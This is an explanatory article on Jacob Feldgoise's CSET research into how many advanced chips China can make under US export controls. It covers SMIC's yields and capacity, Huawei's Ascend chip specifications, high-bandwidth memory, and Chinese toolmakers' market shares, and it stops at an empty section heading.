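# Jacob Feldgoise on China's capacity to make its own advanced chips

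## Who Jacob Feldgoise is and what limits China's chip output

Jacob Feldgoise is a senior data research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. He studies the supply chains behind AI chips, US export controls on those chips, and the supply of skilled workers in new technologies. Much of his writing on chips, most often with his colleague Hanna Dohmen, is about how many advanced chips China can make at home while the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best chips and the machines that make them.

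Feldgoise argues that China can make advanced chips, but only in limited numbers. In a 2024 study for CSET, he and Dohmen traced the shortage to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, appeared to be low. It also had so little capacity for its best process that Huawei, its most important customer for that process, had to choose between phone chips and AI chips. In *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, a 2024 op-ed for *Foreign Affairs*, he, Dohmen and Charles Kupchan added that SMIC's best factories still depended heavily on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment. They predicted that export controls would push Chinese firms to develop their own tools and probably to catch up, but declined to guess when.

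Three kinds of evidence bear on the question. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend AI chips indirectly indicate how well SMIC's factories run. The revenues of companies that build chipmaking machines show how far Chinese suppliers have displaced foreign ones. Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded from these revenues in 2025, again for CSET, that lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, "remains the critical chokepoint". Counts of wafers, AI chips and memory measure output most directly, but they come mostly from other analysts, such as SemiAnalysis in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

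Before he worked on chips, Feldgoise earned a degree in policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University, with a second major in science, technology and public policy and a minor in Chinese studies. Before joining CSET, he was a Boren Scholar in China and a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and he also worked for the US House of Representatives and the Massachusetts attorney general. His early research focused more on people than hardware, including how many foreign doctoral graduates intended to stay in the United States. By 2023 he was writing about export controls and cloud computing, and reporters now call him about topics such as the US government's stake in Intel.

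### The Mate 60 Pro

On August 29, 2023, Huawei launched a smartphone called the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that studies the chips in electronic products, took one apart. The main processor was a Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent more than the older Kirin 9000's. The analysts also measured the spacing of the transistor gates, of the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) and of the lowest layers of wiring. The features were finer than in SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than in a 5nm process. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, its second-generation 7nm process.

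"7nm" is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and no part of the chip has to measure seven nanometres. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, compare such labels to 4G and 5G in mobile networks. The label does indicate density, since a later generation fits more transistors into the same area.

SMIC had reached this generation before. In July 2022 TechInsights found a chip made with SMIC's earlier N+1 process in a Bitcoin-mining machine. Mining chips are easier to make than flagship phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. Their market is also much smaller. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) that Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones that year, roughly half of them with the new chips.

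The US government had spent four years trying to prevent this. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which firms may sell US technology only with a licence. Huawei responded by designing more of its own chips and hiring foundries abroad, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. In May 2020 the department blocked this with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and in August it widened the rule to every such chip sold to Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. In December 2020 the department added SMIC to the Entity List. The Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, needed to ship one to China.

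The Biden administration went further on October 7, 2022. Its rules covered China as a whole and restricted advanced AI chips, as well as the equipment, spare parts and American expertise that a factory needs to make logic chips at 14nm or below. CSIS describes the aim as pushing Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14nm. Ten months later, a phone containing SMIC's 7nm-class chips was on general sale.

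Part of the explanation is that, under the department's 2020 rule for SMIC, officials were to presume refusal only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. Hardly any machine fits that description, because a factory can use most of the same equipment for 14nm chips. Industry sources told CSIS that the overlap between generations sometimes exceeds 90 percent. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, which the department often approved. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, so it did much of the development before the October 2022 rules.

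Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Tanna and Cherney of Reuters that the chip was a "slap in the face" to the United States. But Raimondo said in September that there was "no evidence" China could make such chips at scale. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary at the department, told a House panel that the chip's performance and yields might not match the market for the phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. The dispute was no longer over whether SMIC could make the chip, but over how many it could make and at what cost.

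### Making 7nm-class chips without EUV

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. For each patterned layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto the film through a mask that holds the pattern. A chemical developer then washes away part of the film, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

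The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The usual rule is that the smallest printable half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) equals *k* × wavelength / NA, where NA describes the width of the cone of light the lens can gather and *k* depends on the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35. With *k* at about 0.28, close to its practical minimum, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so the lines are 80 nanometres apart. The finest wiring in a 7nm-class chip is about twice as dense. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print such lines in one exposure.

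SMIC has no EUV machine, so it exposes the most demanding layers several times. In the simplest version, engineers divide a dense pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, switches to the second mask and prints the lines in between. According to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, SMIC's 7nm process uses three to four DUV passes.

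Multiple exposure lowers both the number of wafers a factory can finish and the share of chips on them that work. Each extra pass adds coating, exposure, etching and cleaning, so the wafer spends longer in the factory and ties up machines that could be working on other wafers. Each added step is another chance for a particle to land on the wafer or a film to fail. The second pattern also has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, and where it misses, wires touch or break.

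TSMC reached mass production of 7nm chips in 2018 without EUV. Dick James of TechInsights, in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, blamed the media and politicians for the belief that 7nm required EUV. He wrote that repeated DUV exposure could take SMIC to 5nm and perhaps 3nm, with penalties in yield and cost that a state bent on self-sufficiency might accept. CSIS's explainer had called the EUV ban a "hard stop" on anything smaller than 7nm. Later evidence favours James, as TechInsights has since reported a 5nm-class chip from SMIC, according to RealClearMarkets' *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026). The sceptics have a stronger case on cost, though their numbers are uncertain. CSIS's figure for SMIC's yield, "as low as 15 percent", is a possible low point rather than a measurement.

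### From wafers to working chips

Three quantities fix a factory's output:

**good chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield**

The number of wafers is the factory's capacity, which depends on its machines and on how long each wafer occupies them. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The number of dies per wafer is mostly a matter of geometry, because fewer large dies fit on each one. Yield is the hardest of the three for outsiders to learn, because chipmakers guard it.

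Die size enters twice, since it also affects yield. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random, with an average density *D*. The chance that a die of area *A* escapes all of them is then

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

If there are 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the Kirin 9000S, which measures 107 square millimetres (1.07 square centimetres), has a yield of exp(−0.535), or about 59 percent. The main die of Huawei's original Ascend 910, an AI chip that TSMC made, measures 456 square millimetres, so its yield at the same defect density is exp(−2.28), or about 10 percent.

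CSET calculated that 120 of those large AI dies fit on a wafer. With the same margins, about 560 phone dies would fit. One wafer yields about 330 flawless phone chips or 12 flawless AI dies, so each flawless AI die takes 27 times as much wafer as a phone chip, though it is only a little over four times as large. This is a serious drawback for a company that must divide scarce wafers between phones and AI, as Huawei did.

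| Defects per sq cm (assumed) | Phone die, 107 sq mm: yield | Good phone dies per wafer | AI die, 456 sq mm: yield | Good AI dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 330 | 10% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 430 | 32% | 38 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 500 | 63% | 76 |

The lower rows show why a maturing process matters much more for AI chips than for phone chips. Halving the defect density triples the output of AI dies but raises the output of phone chips by less than a third. A chip designer can get a similar benefit without waiting for the factory to improve, by using smaller dies and joining them in one package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers this strategy for China.

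These defect densities are illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its own. The formula also underestimates how many large dies can be sold, for two reasons. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of them than an even scatter would. More importantly, a die with a defect can often still be sold. The Ascend 910 has 32 identical AI cores of 5.7 square millimetres each, together about 40 percent of the die. If a defect in a core disables only that core, and Huawei sells the chip with that core switched off, then only the remaining 274 square millimetres must be free of defects. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the share of saleable dies rises from 10 percent to about 25 percent.

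A reported yield therefore means little unless we know what was counted as a failure. For example, a Korean press report on the Ascend 910B, the successor that SMIC makes, said that four out of five chips were either useless or merely defective, depending on the translation. Defective chips might still run with some cores disabled. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* considered the first reading unlikely because a total yield of 20 percent would make production financially unreasonable. That is a fair inference for an ordinary company, but it is weaker for Huawei, which has government backing and few other places to buy chips.

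### High-bandwidth memory

An AI accelerator, the finished product that data centres use to train and run AI models, needs fast memory as well as a working processor die. The processor does arithmetic on numbers stored in separate memory chips, so it can work no faster than those numbers arrive. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up their delivery by stacking memory dies, linking them with vertical connections through the silicon, and placing the stacks beside the processor in the same package. The short, wide connection between the stacks and the processor carries far more data per second than a link to ordinary memory elsewhere on a circuit board.

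The best-equipped versions of the Ascend 910B have four memory stacks, which hold 64 gigabytes and deliver up to 1,600 gigabytes a second. At that speed, reading the whole memory once takes a twenty-fifth of a second. A language model that filled the memory and used all its parameters for each piece of a word could therefore produce at most 25 pieces a second for a single user, however fast the processor. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading for several of them, but it still needs fast memory.

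The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits how many accelerators China can make. A factory with enough good dies for 100,000 chips but enough memory for only 40,000 can ship 40,000. Only three companies make HBM at a globally competitive scale, according to Freed, Pilz and colleagues' *High Bandwidth Memory* (2026). China's leading HBM firm, ChangXin Memory Technologies, cannot buy EUV machines or some of the other tools that make production efficient, as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI identified HBM as the main constraint on Huawei's AI chips and expected it to start easing only by 2028, as Chinese production grows.

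## What Huawei's chip specifications show about SMIC's yield and capacity

SMIC publishes neither its yield nor its capacity at 7nm, so Feldgoise and Dohmen looked for evidence of both in the chips of its main customer, Huawei. *Pushing the Limits*, their 2024 study for CSET, compares two generations of Huawei's AI chips, using documentation for the chips and for more than 20 servers that contain them. TSMC made the first generation, the Ascend 910, from 2019 until the US rules of 2020 stopped it. Huawei then designed the Ascend 910B, which first appeared in technical documents in October 2022 and which Huawei probably began offering to outside customers in 2023. The 910B is easy to confuse with the "Ascend 910 B", with a space, which is a first-generation model that Huawei also sold.

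### From 320 to 400 TFLOPS

Huawei's best Ascend 910 has a peak performance of 320 TFLOPS, and its best 910B has 400. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, has 312. These are theoretical maximums: the number of operations a chip can perform in one clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second. For the 910B, CSET used the formula

**TFLOPS = 8,704 × active AI cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000**

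where 8,704 is the number of operations one core performs per cycle. The formula exposed an error in Huawei's documents. They listed 20 cores and a clock speed of 1.65 GHz for both the 910B3 and the 910B4, but 313 TFLOPS for the first and 280 for the second. At 1.65 GHz the formula gives 287. At 1.8 GHz, the speed of the 910B2, it gives 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 313. Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded that the 910B3 really runs at 1.8 GHz.

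Each core has a matrix unit, which does the large multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work, and one or two vector units, which do simpler operations on lists of numbers. Feldgoise and Dohmen attributed 40 of the 80 TFLOPS between the 910 and the 910B to a faster clock and 20 to a second vector unit in each core. The other 20 came from a change in how Huawei counted. It left the vector units out of the 910's total, probably because machine-learning software could not use them, but included them in the 910B's. The 910 would have had 340 TFLOPS under the newer method, so the like-for-like gain is 60 TFLOPS, or 18 percent, rather than 25 percent.

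The 40 TFLOPS from clock speed only make sense as a net figure, because the 910B has fewer cores than the 910. Without the vector units, and using CSET's split, the 910 delivers 320 TFLOPS from 32 cores, or 10 per core, while the 910B delivers 360 from 25, or 14.4 per core. The clock speed must therefore have risen by more than 40 percent, but having fewer cores cancelled most of the benefit. Huawei made up for the missing cores by running the remaining ones faster, which uses more power.

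Huawei also made improvements that peak performance doesn't measure. The 910B has twice as much on-chip memory, and most models have more and faster high-bandwidth memory. Even so, Huawei's American competitors increased peak performance much faster. Nvidia went from 312 TFLOPS with the A100 to 989.5 with the H100, and AMD went from 383 with the MI250X to 1,307 with the MI300X. Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded that Huawei was still innovating under export controls but falling behind.

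### Why the 910B has fewer active cores

The first-generation models have 30 to 32 active cores, and the 910B models have 20 to 25. The cores are very similar, so CSET's analysts saw two likely reasons for the drop. Huawei may have kept a 32-core die and switched off cores that did not work, in which case SMIC's yield was low. Or it may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips from each wafer, in which case SMIC's capacity was scarce.

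In their example, removing six cores from the original layout and changing nothing else would shrink the die from 456 to 422 square millimetres. A wafer would then hold 131 dies instead of 120, a gain of 9 percent. But Huawei also enlarged the shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, which takes up a lot of silicon. The space from the missing cores may have gone to the cache, in which case the core count would reflect a design choice as much as a shortage of wafers.

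The low-yield explanation has a bigger problem, at least if random defects are the cause. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 32-core die would lose about one core on average. Losing seven, which would leave 25, would take about 4.3 defects per square centimetre. But the rest of the die, about 274 square millimetres of cache, wiring and control circuits, also has to work. At that density, only about seven dies in a million would have no defects in that area, and SMIC would need more than a thousand wafers to make one working chip. Spare circuits in the cache can repair some defects, but hardly enough to make such a high defect density plausible.

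Slow cores are a more plausible form of low yield. Transistors vary across a wafer, and a core that works at the old clock speed may fail when the speed is 40 percent higher. Huawei could have had many cores that were free of defects but too slow to use. The documents list only active cores, so someone would have to open a 910B and count the cores physically present to find out. A count of 32 would suggest low yield, while 25 or 26 would suggest a smaller design.

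A smaller change within the second generation may be better evidence about yield. Feldgoise and Dohmen believe that Huawei cut the top model, the 910B1, from 25 active cores to 24. Assume that the die has 25 cores in all, each about as large as the old ones, and that there are again 0.5 defects per square centimetre. All 25 cores would then work on about 49 percent of dies, and at least 24 would work on about 84 percent. By giving up one core in 25, Huawei could have sold far more of its dies as the top model. Chip designers everywhere make this trade, so the cut shows that SMIC's yield was imperfect but not that it was unusually bad.

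### TSMC-made dies in the 910B

Feldgoise and Dohmen took the 910B to be a product of SMIC's N+2 process, relying on outside reports, including one in the *Financial Times*. This was the common view at the time, but in late 2024 it turned out to be incomplete. Investigators had found a TSMC-made chip inside an Ascend 910B, according to PhoneArena's *Chinese firm whose chip was found in Huawei's AI processor*. The chip's designer on paper was Sophgo, a Chinese firm affiliated with Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining equipment. The Biden administration prepared to put Sophgo on the Entity List. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reported that Huawei bought more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies.

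This weakens the inference from the core count to poor yield at SMIC. TSMC had far more experience with 7nm chips than SMIC. If many 910Bs contain TSMC dies, SMIC's poor yield cannot by itself explain why those chips have only 20 to 25 active cores. It could still be the reason if Huawei used both foundries and set a single specification that SMIC could meet. That is possible, since customers expect chips with the same name to perform alike, but the specifications provide no evidence for it.

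The discovery also weakens part of CSET's account of domestic production. Feldgoise and Dohmen called the 910B "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100 and pointed to buyers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK. Those sales show that Huawei had chips to sell, but not that SMIC had made them. Feldgoise and Dohmen also estimated that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and make it in China. That period, from the 2020 rule to the first documents in 2022, measures how long the redesign took, but production in China at any scale may have taken longer.

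However, the discovery supports their broader case that SMIC was short of capacity. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes the argument that no outsider knows how many Ascend dies came from SMIC, and that a large TSMC share would be bad news about enforcement but good news for the United States, because it would mean that SMIC was struggling. Huawei took a serious legal and commercial risk by secretly buying from TSMC, and it would have had less reason to do so if SMIC could have supplied enough good dies at a reasonable price. The purchases are stronger evidence of scarcity than the core count, but they are not conclusive, since TSMC's dies may also have been cheaper or better, and a company under sanctions has good reason to stockpile.

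### The two-die 910C

Feldgoise and Dohmen also found documents for a third chip, the Ascend 910C. Early versions of the documents listed 50 cores for the top model, twice as many as the 910B1 had, and later versions listed 24. They inferred that Huawei had meant to double the 910B's performance but scaled back the plan, "potentially due to manufacturing issues". On August 13, 2024, however, *The Wall Street Journal* cited a CSET data snapshot in an article reporting that Huawei was preparing a 910C to challenge Nvidia (CSET, *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions*, 2024). The 910C that Huawei eventually sold joins two 910B-type dies in one package. Two dies with 25 cores each would have 50 in total, so the early documents probably described something close to the final product, and if Huawei did scale back its plan, it did so only temporarily.

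The two-die 910C does not show that SMIC's process had improved. A single die with twice the area of the original 910 would measure 912 square millimetres, more than the roughly 858 that a lithography machine can expose at once. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, fewer than 3 percent of such dies would be free of defects, compared with 16 percent of dies half the size. Huawei gets a faster product from the same factory by testing the smaller dies first and joining only good ones, but each 910C requires two good dies.

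Feldgoise and Dohmen misjudged what would become of the 910C, but they had recognized the potential of the method behind it by July 2024. According to a copy of the CSET analysts' op-ed for *Foreign Affairs*, they and Kupchan wrote that chip designers were joining several weaker chips into one stronger package, that Chinese firms were following with government support, and that this could help China keep pace. Feldgoise and Dohmen also wrote in *Pushing the Limits* that Huawei's future depended on whether advances in design and packaging could compensate for the manufacturing tools it could not buy.

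### What the yield estimates mean for AI chips

Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote that SMIC's yields "appear to be low" but did not give a percentage. Most of others' early statements were just as vague. A senior US official called the 7nm process "low-yield", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. Kendler of the Commerce Department told Congress that the Mate 60 Pro's chip performed worse than what Huawei had years earlier. That comparison was fair, since the phone's Kirin 9000S runs at lower clock speeds than the TSMC-made Kirin 9000 of 2020, as Tom's Hardware noted. But the older chip was made on a 5nm process, so the newer one could be slower even if SMIC's 7nm process was working well.

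Some evidence pointed the other way from the start. The Kirin 9000S contains a small processor core, the Arm A510, that Qualcomm also used in a 2022 phone chip made on Samsung's more advanced 4nm-class process. The two versions were nearly equal in speed and power use, and SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* treated this as a sign that N+2 was better than most people in the West realised. Because both chips use the same core design, the comparison is good evidence of the quality of SMIC's transistors, but it is little evidence of how many dies SMIC had to throw away. Huawei's next phones are better evidence on that point. In 2023 many experts thought that the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off, but in April 2024 Huawei began selling the Pura 70 series, also with advanced chips (Lim, 2024, *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips*).

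Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes the most specific figures, which come from Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen. Sankar put SMIC's 7nm yield at 60 to 70 percent, up from less than 40 percent in late 2023, and its 7nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month, of which Huawei had bought about 15,000. He based these numbers on conversations with suppliers. The yields presumably refer to phone chips, because he was forecasting Huawei's phone shipments for 2025.

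The table uses the random-defect formula to convert Sankar's phone-chip yields into yields for the much larger AI dies. It assumes a phone die the size of the Kirin 9000S and an AI die with the layout of the original Ascend 910. An AI die counts as saleable if all its defects fall in cores that Huawei can switch off.

| Phone-chip yield | Defects per sq cm (implied) | Flawless AI dies | Saleable AI dies | Phone chips given up per saleable AI die |
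|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (upper limit for late 2023) | 0.86 | 2% | 10% | about 20 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 11% | 27% | about 10 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 22% | 40% | about 8 |

These results suggest that several of the conflicting yield figures are compatible. At a phone yield of 70 percent, about 78 percent of the AI dies would have at least one defect, which is close to the Korean report that four out of five Ascend 910B chips were useless or defective. Huawei could still sell a good number of those defective dies. US officials could also call the process low-yield even though Huawei sold millions of phones.

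The last column quantifies the choice that Feldgoise and Dohmen said Huawei faced between phone chips and AI chips. If Huawei moved 1,000 of its 15,000 monthly wafers from phones to AI, it would lose roughly 340,000 to 390,000 phone chips and gain about 32,000 to 48,000 saleable AI dies. In late 2023, the same move would have gained it fewer than 12,000 AI dies. The choice was therefore hardest when they wrote about it and became easier as the process matured. This fits their expectation that the constraint would last "at least in the short term", until SMIC improved its yields and added capacity.

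Capacity also seems to have grown. Sankar's figure of 20,000 wafers a month is less than half of SemiAnalysis' 45,000 for the end of 2025, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers processes beyond 7nm. Capacity may have grown partly because SMIC acquired more foreign machines. Zafar writes in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that, according to industry sources cited in a CSIS report, SMIC overcame a key bottleneck at 7nm by acquiring American deposition tools, which lay down thin films on the wafer, and other equipment.

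### The Kirin 9030 and SMIC's N+3 process

In late 2025 SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in another Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030. N+3 is much less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to measurements in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, so the "5nm-class" label in some press coverage is generous. The firm's analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy described N+3 as a scaled extension of N+2. SMIC developed it with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

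SemiAnalysis took the same chip apart in 2026 and found that its finest metal lines are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 nanometres in Intel's newest processors, which use the far more advanced 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) conceded in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that this comparison was cherry-picked. Transistor density also depends on the spacing of the gates and on how much wiring each circuit needs, and Intel saves space by moving the power lines to the back of the wafer. SMIC's N+3 process trails 18A in density by 38 percent, Luke James (2026) reported in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*. Ahmad and Wagner found its density about level with that of N6, a refined 7nm process that TSMC brought into production in 2020.

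SMIC is therefore about five years behind TSMC at this level of density. In their July 2024 op-ed, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Kupchan wrote that SMIC was five to six years behind the state of the art. Both companies have advanced since then, and N+3 does not show that the gap has closed.

The narrow metal lines are also likely to hurt yield. Two DUV exposures can print lines about 40 nanometres apart but not 32.5, so SMIC has to divide the pattern further or multiply the lines with extra films and etching. Krishnamurthy therefore expected "significant yield challenges", though he did not give a figure. The effect would be greatest for AI chips, which have large dies. If the defect density rose from 0.4 to 0.8 per square centimetre, the yield of a phone die would fall from 65 to 42 percent, while the share of saleable AI dies would fall from 33 to 11 percent. Huawei therefore had good reason to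 use N+3 in a phone first, and the Kirin 9030 is weak evidence that SMIC can make large AI dies on the same process at a tolerable cost.

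## What equipment sales and stockpiles show about future capacity

A higher yield gives SMIC more working chips from each wafer, but it needs more machines to process more wafers. It can buy the machines from Chinese toolmakers, or from foreign ones whose governments allow the sale.

### How tools set a factory's capacity

Lithography and etching are part of a cycle that a wafer goes through dozens of times. Deposition tools add the films that will carry the patterns, and cleaning tools strip off the remaining light-sensitive layer after etching. Chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) tools then polish the surface flat for the next layer. At some stages, ion implanters also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

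The group of machines with the least capacity limits the whole factory. If a factory has enough deposition tools for 50,000 wafers a month but enough lithography machines for only 30,000, it makes 30,000. For lithography, the limit is

**wafers per month = machines × passes per machine per month ÷ passes per wafer**

SMIC's best lithography machines are immersion DUV machines, which use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. If each machine can handle 80,000 passes a month and a 7nm-class wafer needs 40 passes, many of them because some layers are exposed more than once, one machine supports 2,000 wafers a month. The 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC would then take about 23 machines. If a finer process needed 60 passes, the same 23 machines would support only about 31,000 wafers. These inputs are round guesses, but only a large error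 in the result would change the conclusions that follow.

### Chinese toolmakers' market shares

*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, a July 2025 study by Feldgoise and Dohmen for CSET, measures how much world market share Chinese toolmakers have gained. It uses revenues that companies report to TechInsights, which supplements them with public information and modelling. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms gained 8 percentage points in polishing tools, 6 in etch and clean tools, and 6 in deposition tools, but almost nothing in lithography. The first three were among the five largest gains by any country in the main types of fabrication equipment.

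Polishing was the easiest of these markets to enter because the tools are less complex. China's share jumped from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, and nearly all of the gain came from one company, Hwatsing Technology. The jump came just after the US rules of October 2022, which fits Feldgoise and Dohmen's view that export controls pushed Chinese factories towards domestic suppliers.

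The gains in etching may matter more to SMIC, since multiple exposure requires so much etching. Chinese firms had 11 percent of the market for dry etch tools in 2024, up 9 percentage points in five years, while American firms had 59 percent. In deposition, the Chinese firm NAURA went from 1 to 10 percent of the market for physical vapour deposition, but all Chinese firms together had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films in layers about one atom thick and is critical for the most advanced chips.

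Dutch firms had 79 percent of the lithography market and Japanese firms had 17 percent. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, had 4 percent of sales of i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light to make older kinds of chips. Feldgoise and Dohmen called lithography "the critical chokepoint", citing SMEE's weakness even in this older technology.

A year later, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) repeated the exercise with data for 2025 in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*. They found that China's share of deposition tools had risen by another 2.4 percentage points, about twice the average yearly gain of the previous five years. The largest gain, 2.8 points, was in ion implanters, where Chinese firms had lost share between 2019 and 2024. Their share of lithography was 0.2 percent.

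Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market understate how much Chinese factories rely on Chinese tools, because these toolmakers sell mostly at home. Domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese equipment market rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, which projects 39 percent by 2030. The table compares CSET's world figures with the shares inside China from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026).

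| Tool type | Change in Chinese firms' world share, 2019–2024 (CSET) | World share, 2025 (CSET) | Share inside China, 2025 (Yole Group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | +8 points | 12.6% | over 30% |
| Etch and clean | +6 points | 10.2% | over 30% |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% | over 30% |
| Lithography | near zero | 0.2% | under 5% |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Chinese firms have 9.8 percent of the world market for deposition tools and just over 30 percent of the Chinese market. If they sold all their tools at home, China would be buying nearly a third of the world's deposition tools, which is plausible for the world's largest equipment market.

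Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese tools made up 35 percent of those installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier. This is higher than Yole's overall figure of 23.2 percent, but both could be right if Wang's share is by number of machines and Yole's is by value. The average Chinese tool would then cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible because nearly all lithography machines, the most expensive tools in a factory, come from abroad.

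Feldgoise and Dohmen warned against reading too much into market shares, which they called a "lagging indicator of innovation". A company may spend years developing a machine before it sells one. Their data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so if Huawei made a lithography machine for its own factories, the machine would not appear. The data don't show where a tool was sold either. An etching tool counts the same whether it goes to SMIC's 7nm lines or to a factory that makes simple chips for cars.

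Assigning companies to countries also complicates the data. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that publishes the data, counts each company under the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. By that measure, China and Japan each have 35 percent of the dry stripping market, which is worth about $300 million. But the leading supplier is Mattson Technology, an American-based firm that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

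A share of 0.2 percent is strong evidence that Chinese factories cannot yet buy many lithography machines from Chinese firms, but it is much weaker evidence about how close Chinese engineers are to a working machine.

### Packaging and test tools

The two CSET studies seem to conflict on the last stage of production, when factories test and package chips. The first reported that Chinese firms gained 4 percentage points of market share in advanced packaging tools and 5 in test tools between 2019 and 2024. According to the second, they lost some share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools in 2025.

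Both can be true, since a fall in one year need not cancel the gains of the previous five. A firm's share can also fall while its sales grow, if the market grows faster. For example, if the whole market grew by 20 percent and Chinese firms' sales in it by 10 percent, a Chinese share of 7 percent would fall to 6.4 percent. Advantest, a large Japanese maker of test equipment, increased its sales by about 20 percent in its last fiscal year, according to a Nikkei report that TrendForce (2026) summarised. Demand for AI chips, which need long and complex tests, may have helped foreign suppliers grow faster than Chinese ones.

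The earlier gains were also less relevant to AI chips than they seem. Chinese firms had 69 percent of the market for machines that test linear and discrete chips, which are simple components, but only 5 percent of the market for machines that test systems-on-a-chip, which are complex processors. CSET's category of advanced packaging tools includes only fabrication tools adapted for packaging, not bonding machines such as the thermocompression bonders that manufacturers use to stack high-bandwidth memory. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms lost share in the category that includes bonding machines. For now, the packaging advances that Feldgoise and Dohmen thought might help Huawei also depend heavily on foreign machines.

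### Record revenues and thinner margins

Feldgoise and Dohmen expected Chinese toolmakers to put some of their new revenue into research on more advanced tools, and expected mergers to strengthen a few national champions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*, the etching specialist AMEC had more than five times as much revenue in 2025 as in 2020, and Piotech, which makes deposition equipment, had about 13 times as much. But Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, saw signs that margins were shrinking as Chinese suppliers undercut one another. Thinner margins leave less money for research, unless the state makes up the difference. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) reports that Chinese equipment makers are also aggressively pursuing mergers and acquisitions, as Feldgoise and Dohmen expected.

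Chinese policy guarantees customers for domestic equipment makers. Chipmakers must now buy more than half of their equipment from domestic suppliers when they start new production, according to a Japanese press report that TrendForce cites. A factory could meet that rule with Chinese etching, deposition and polishing tools and still import all its lithography machines.

### Imports and the stockpile

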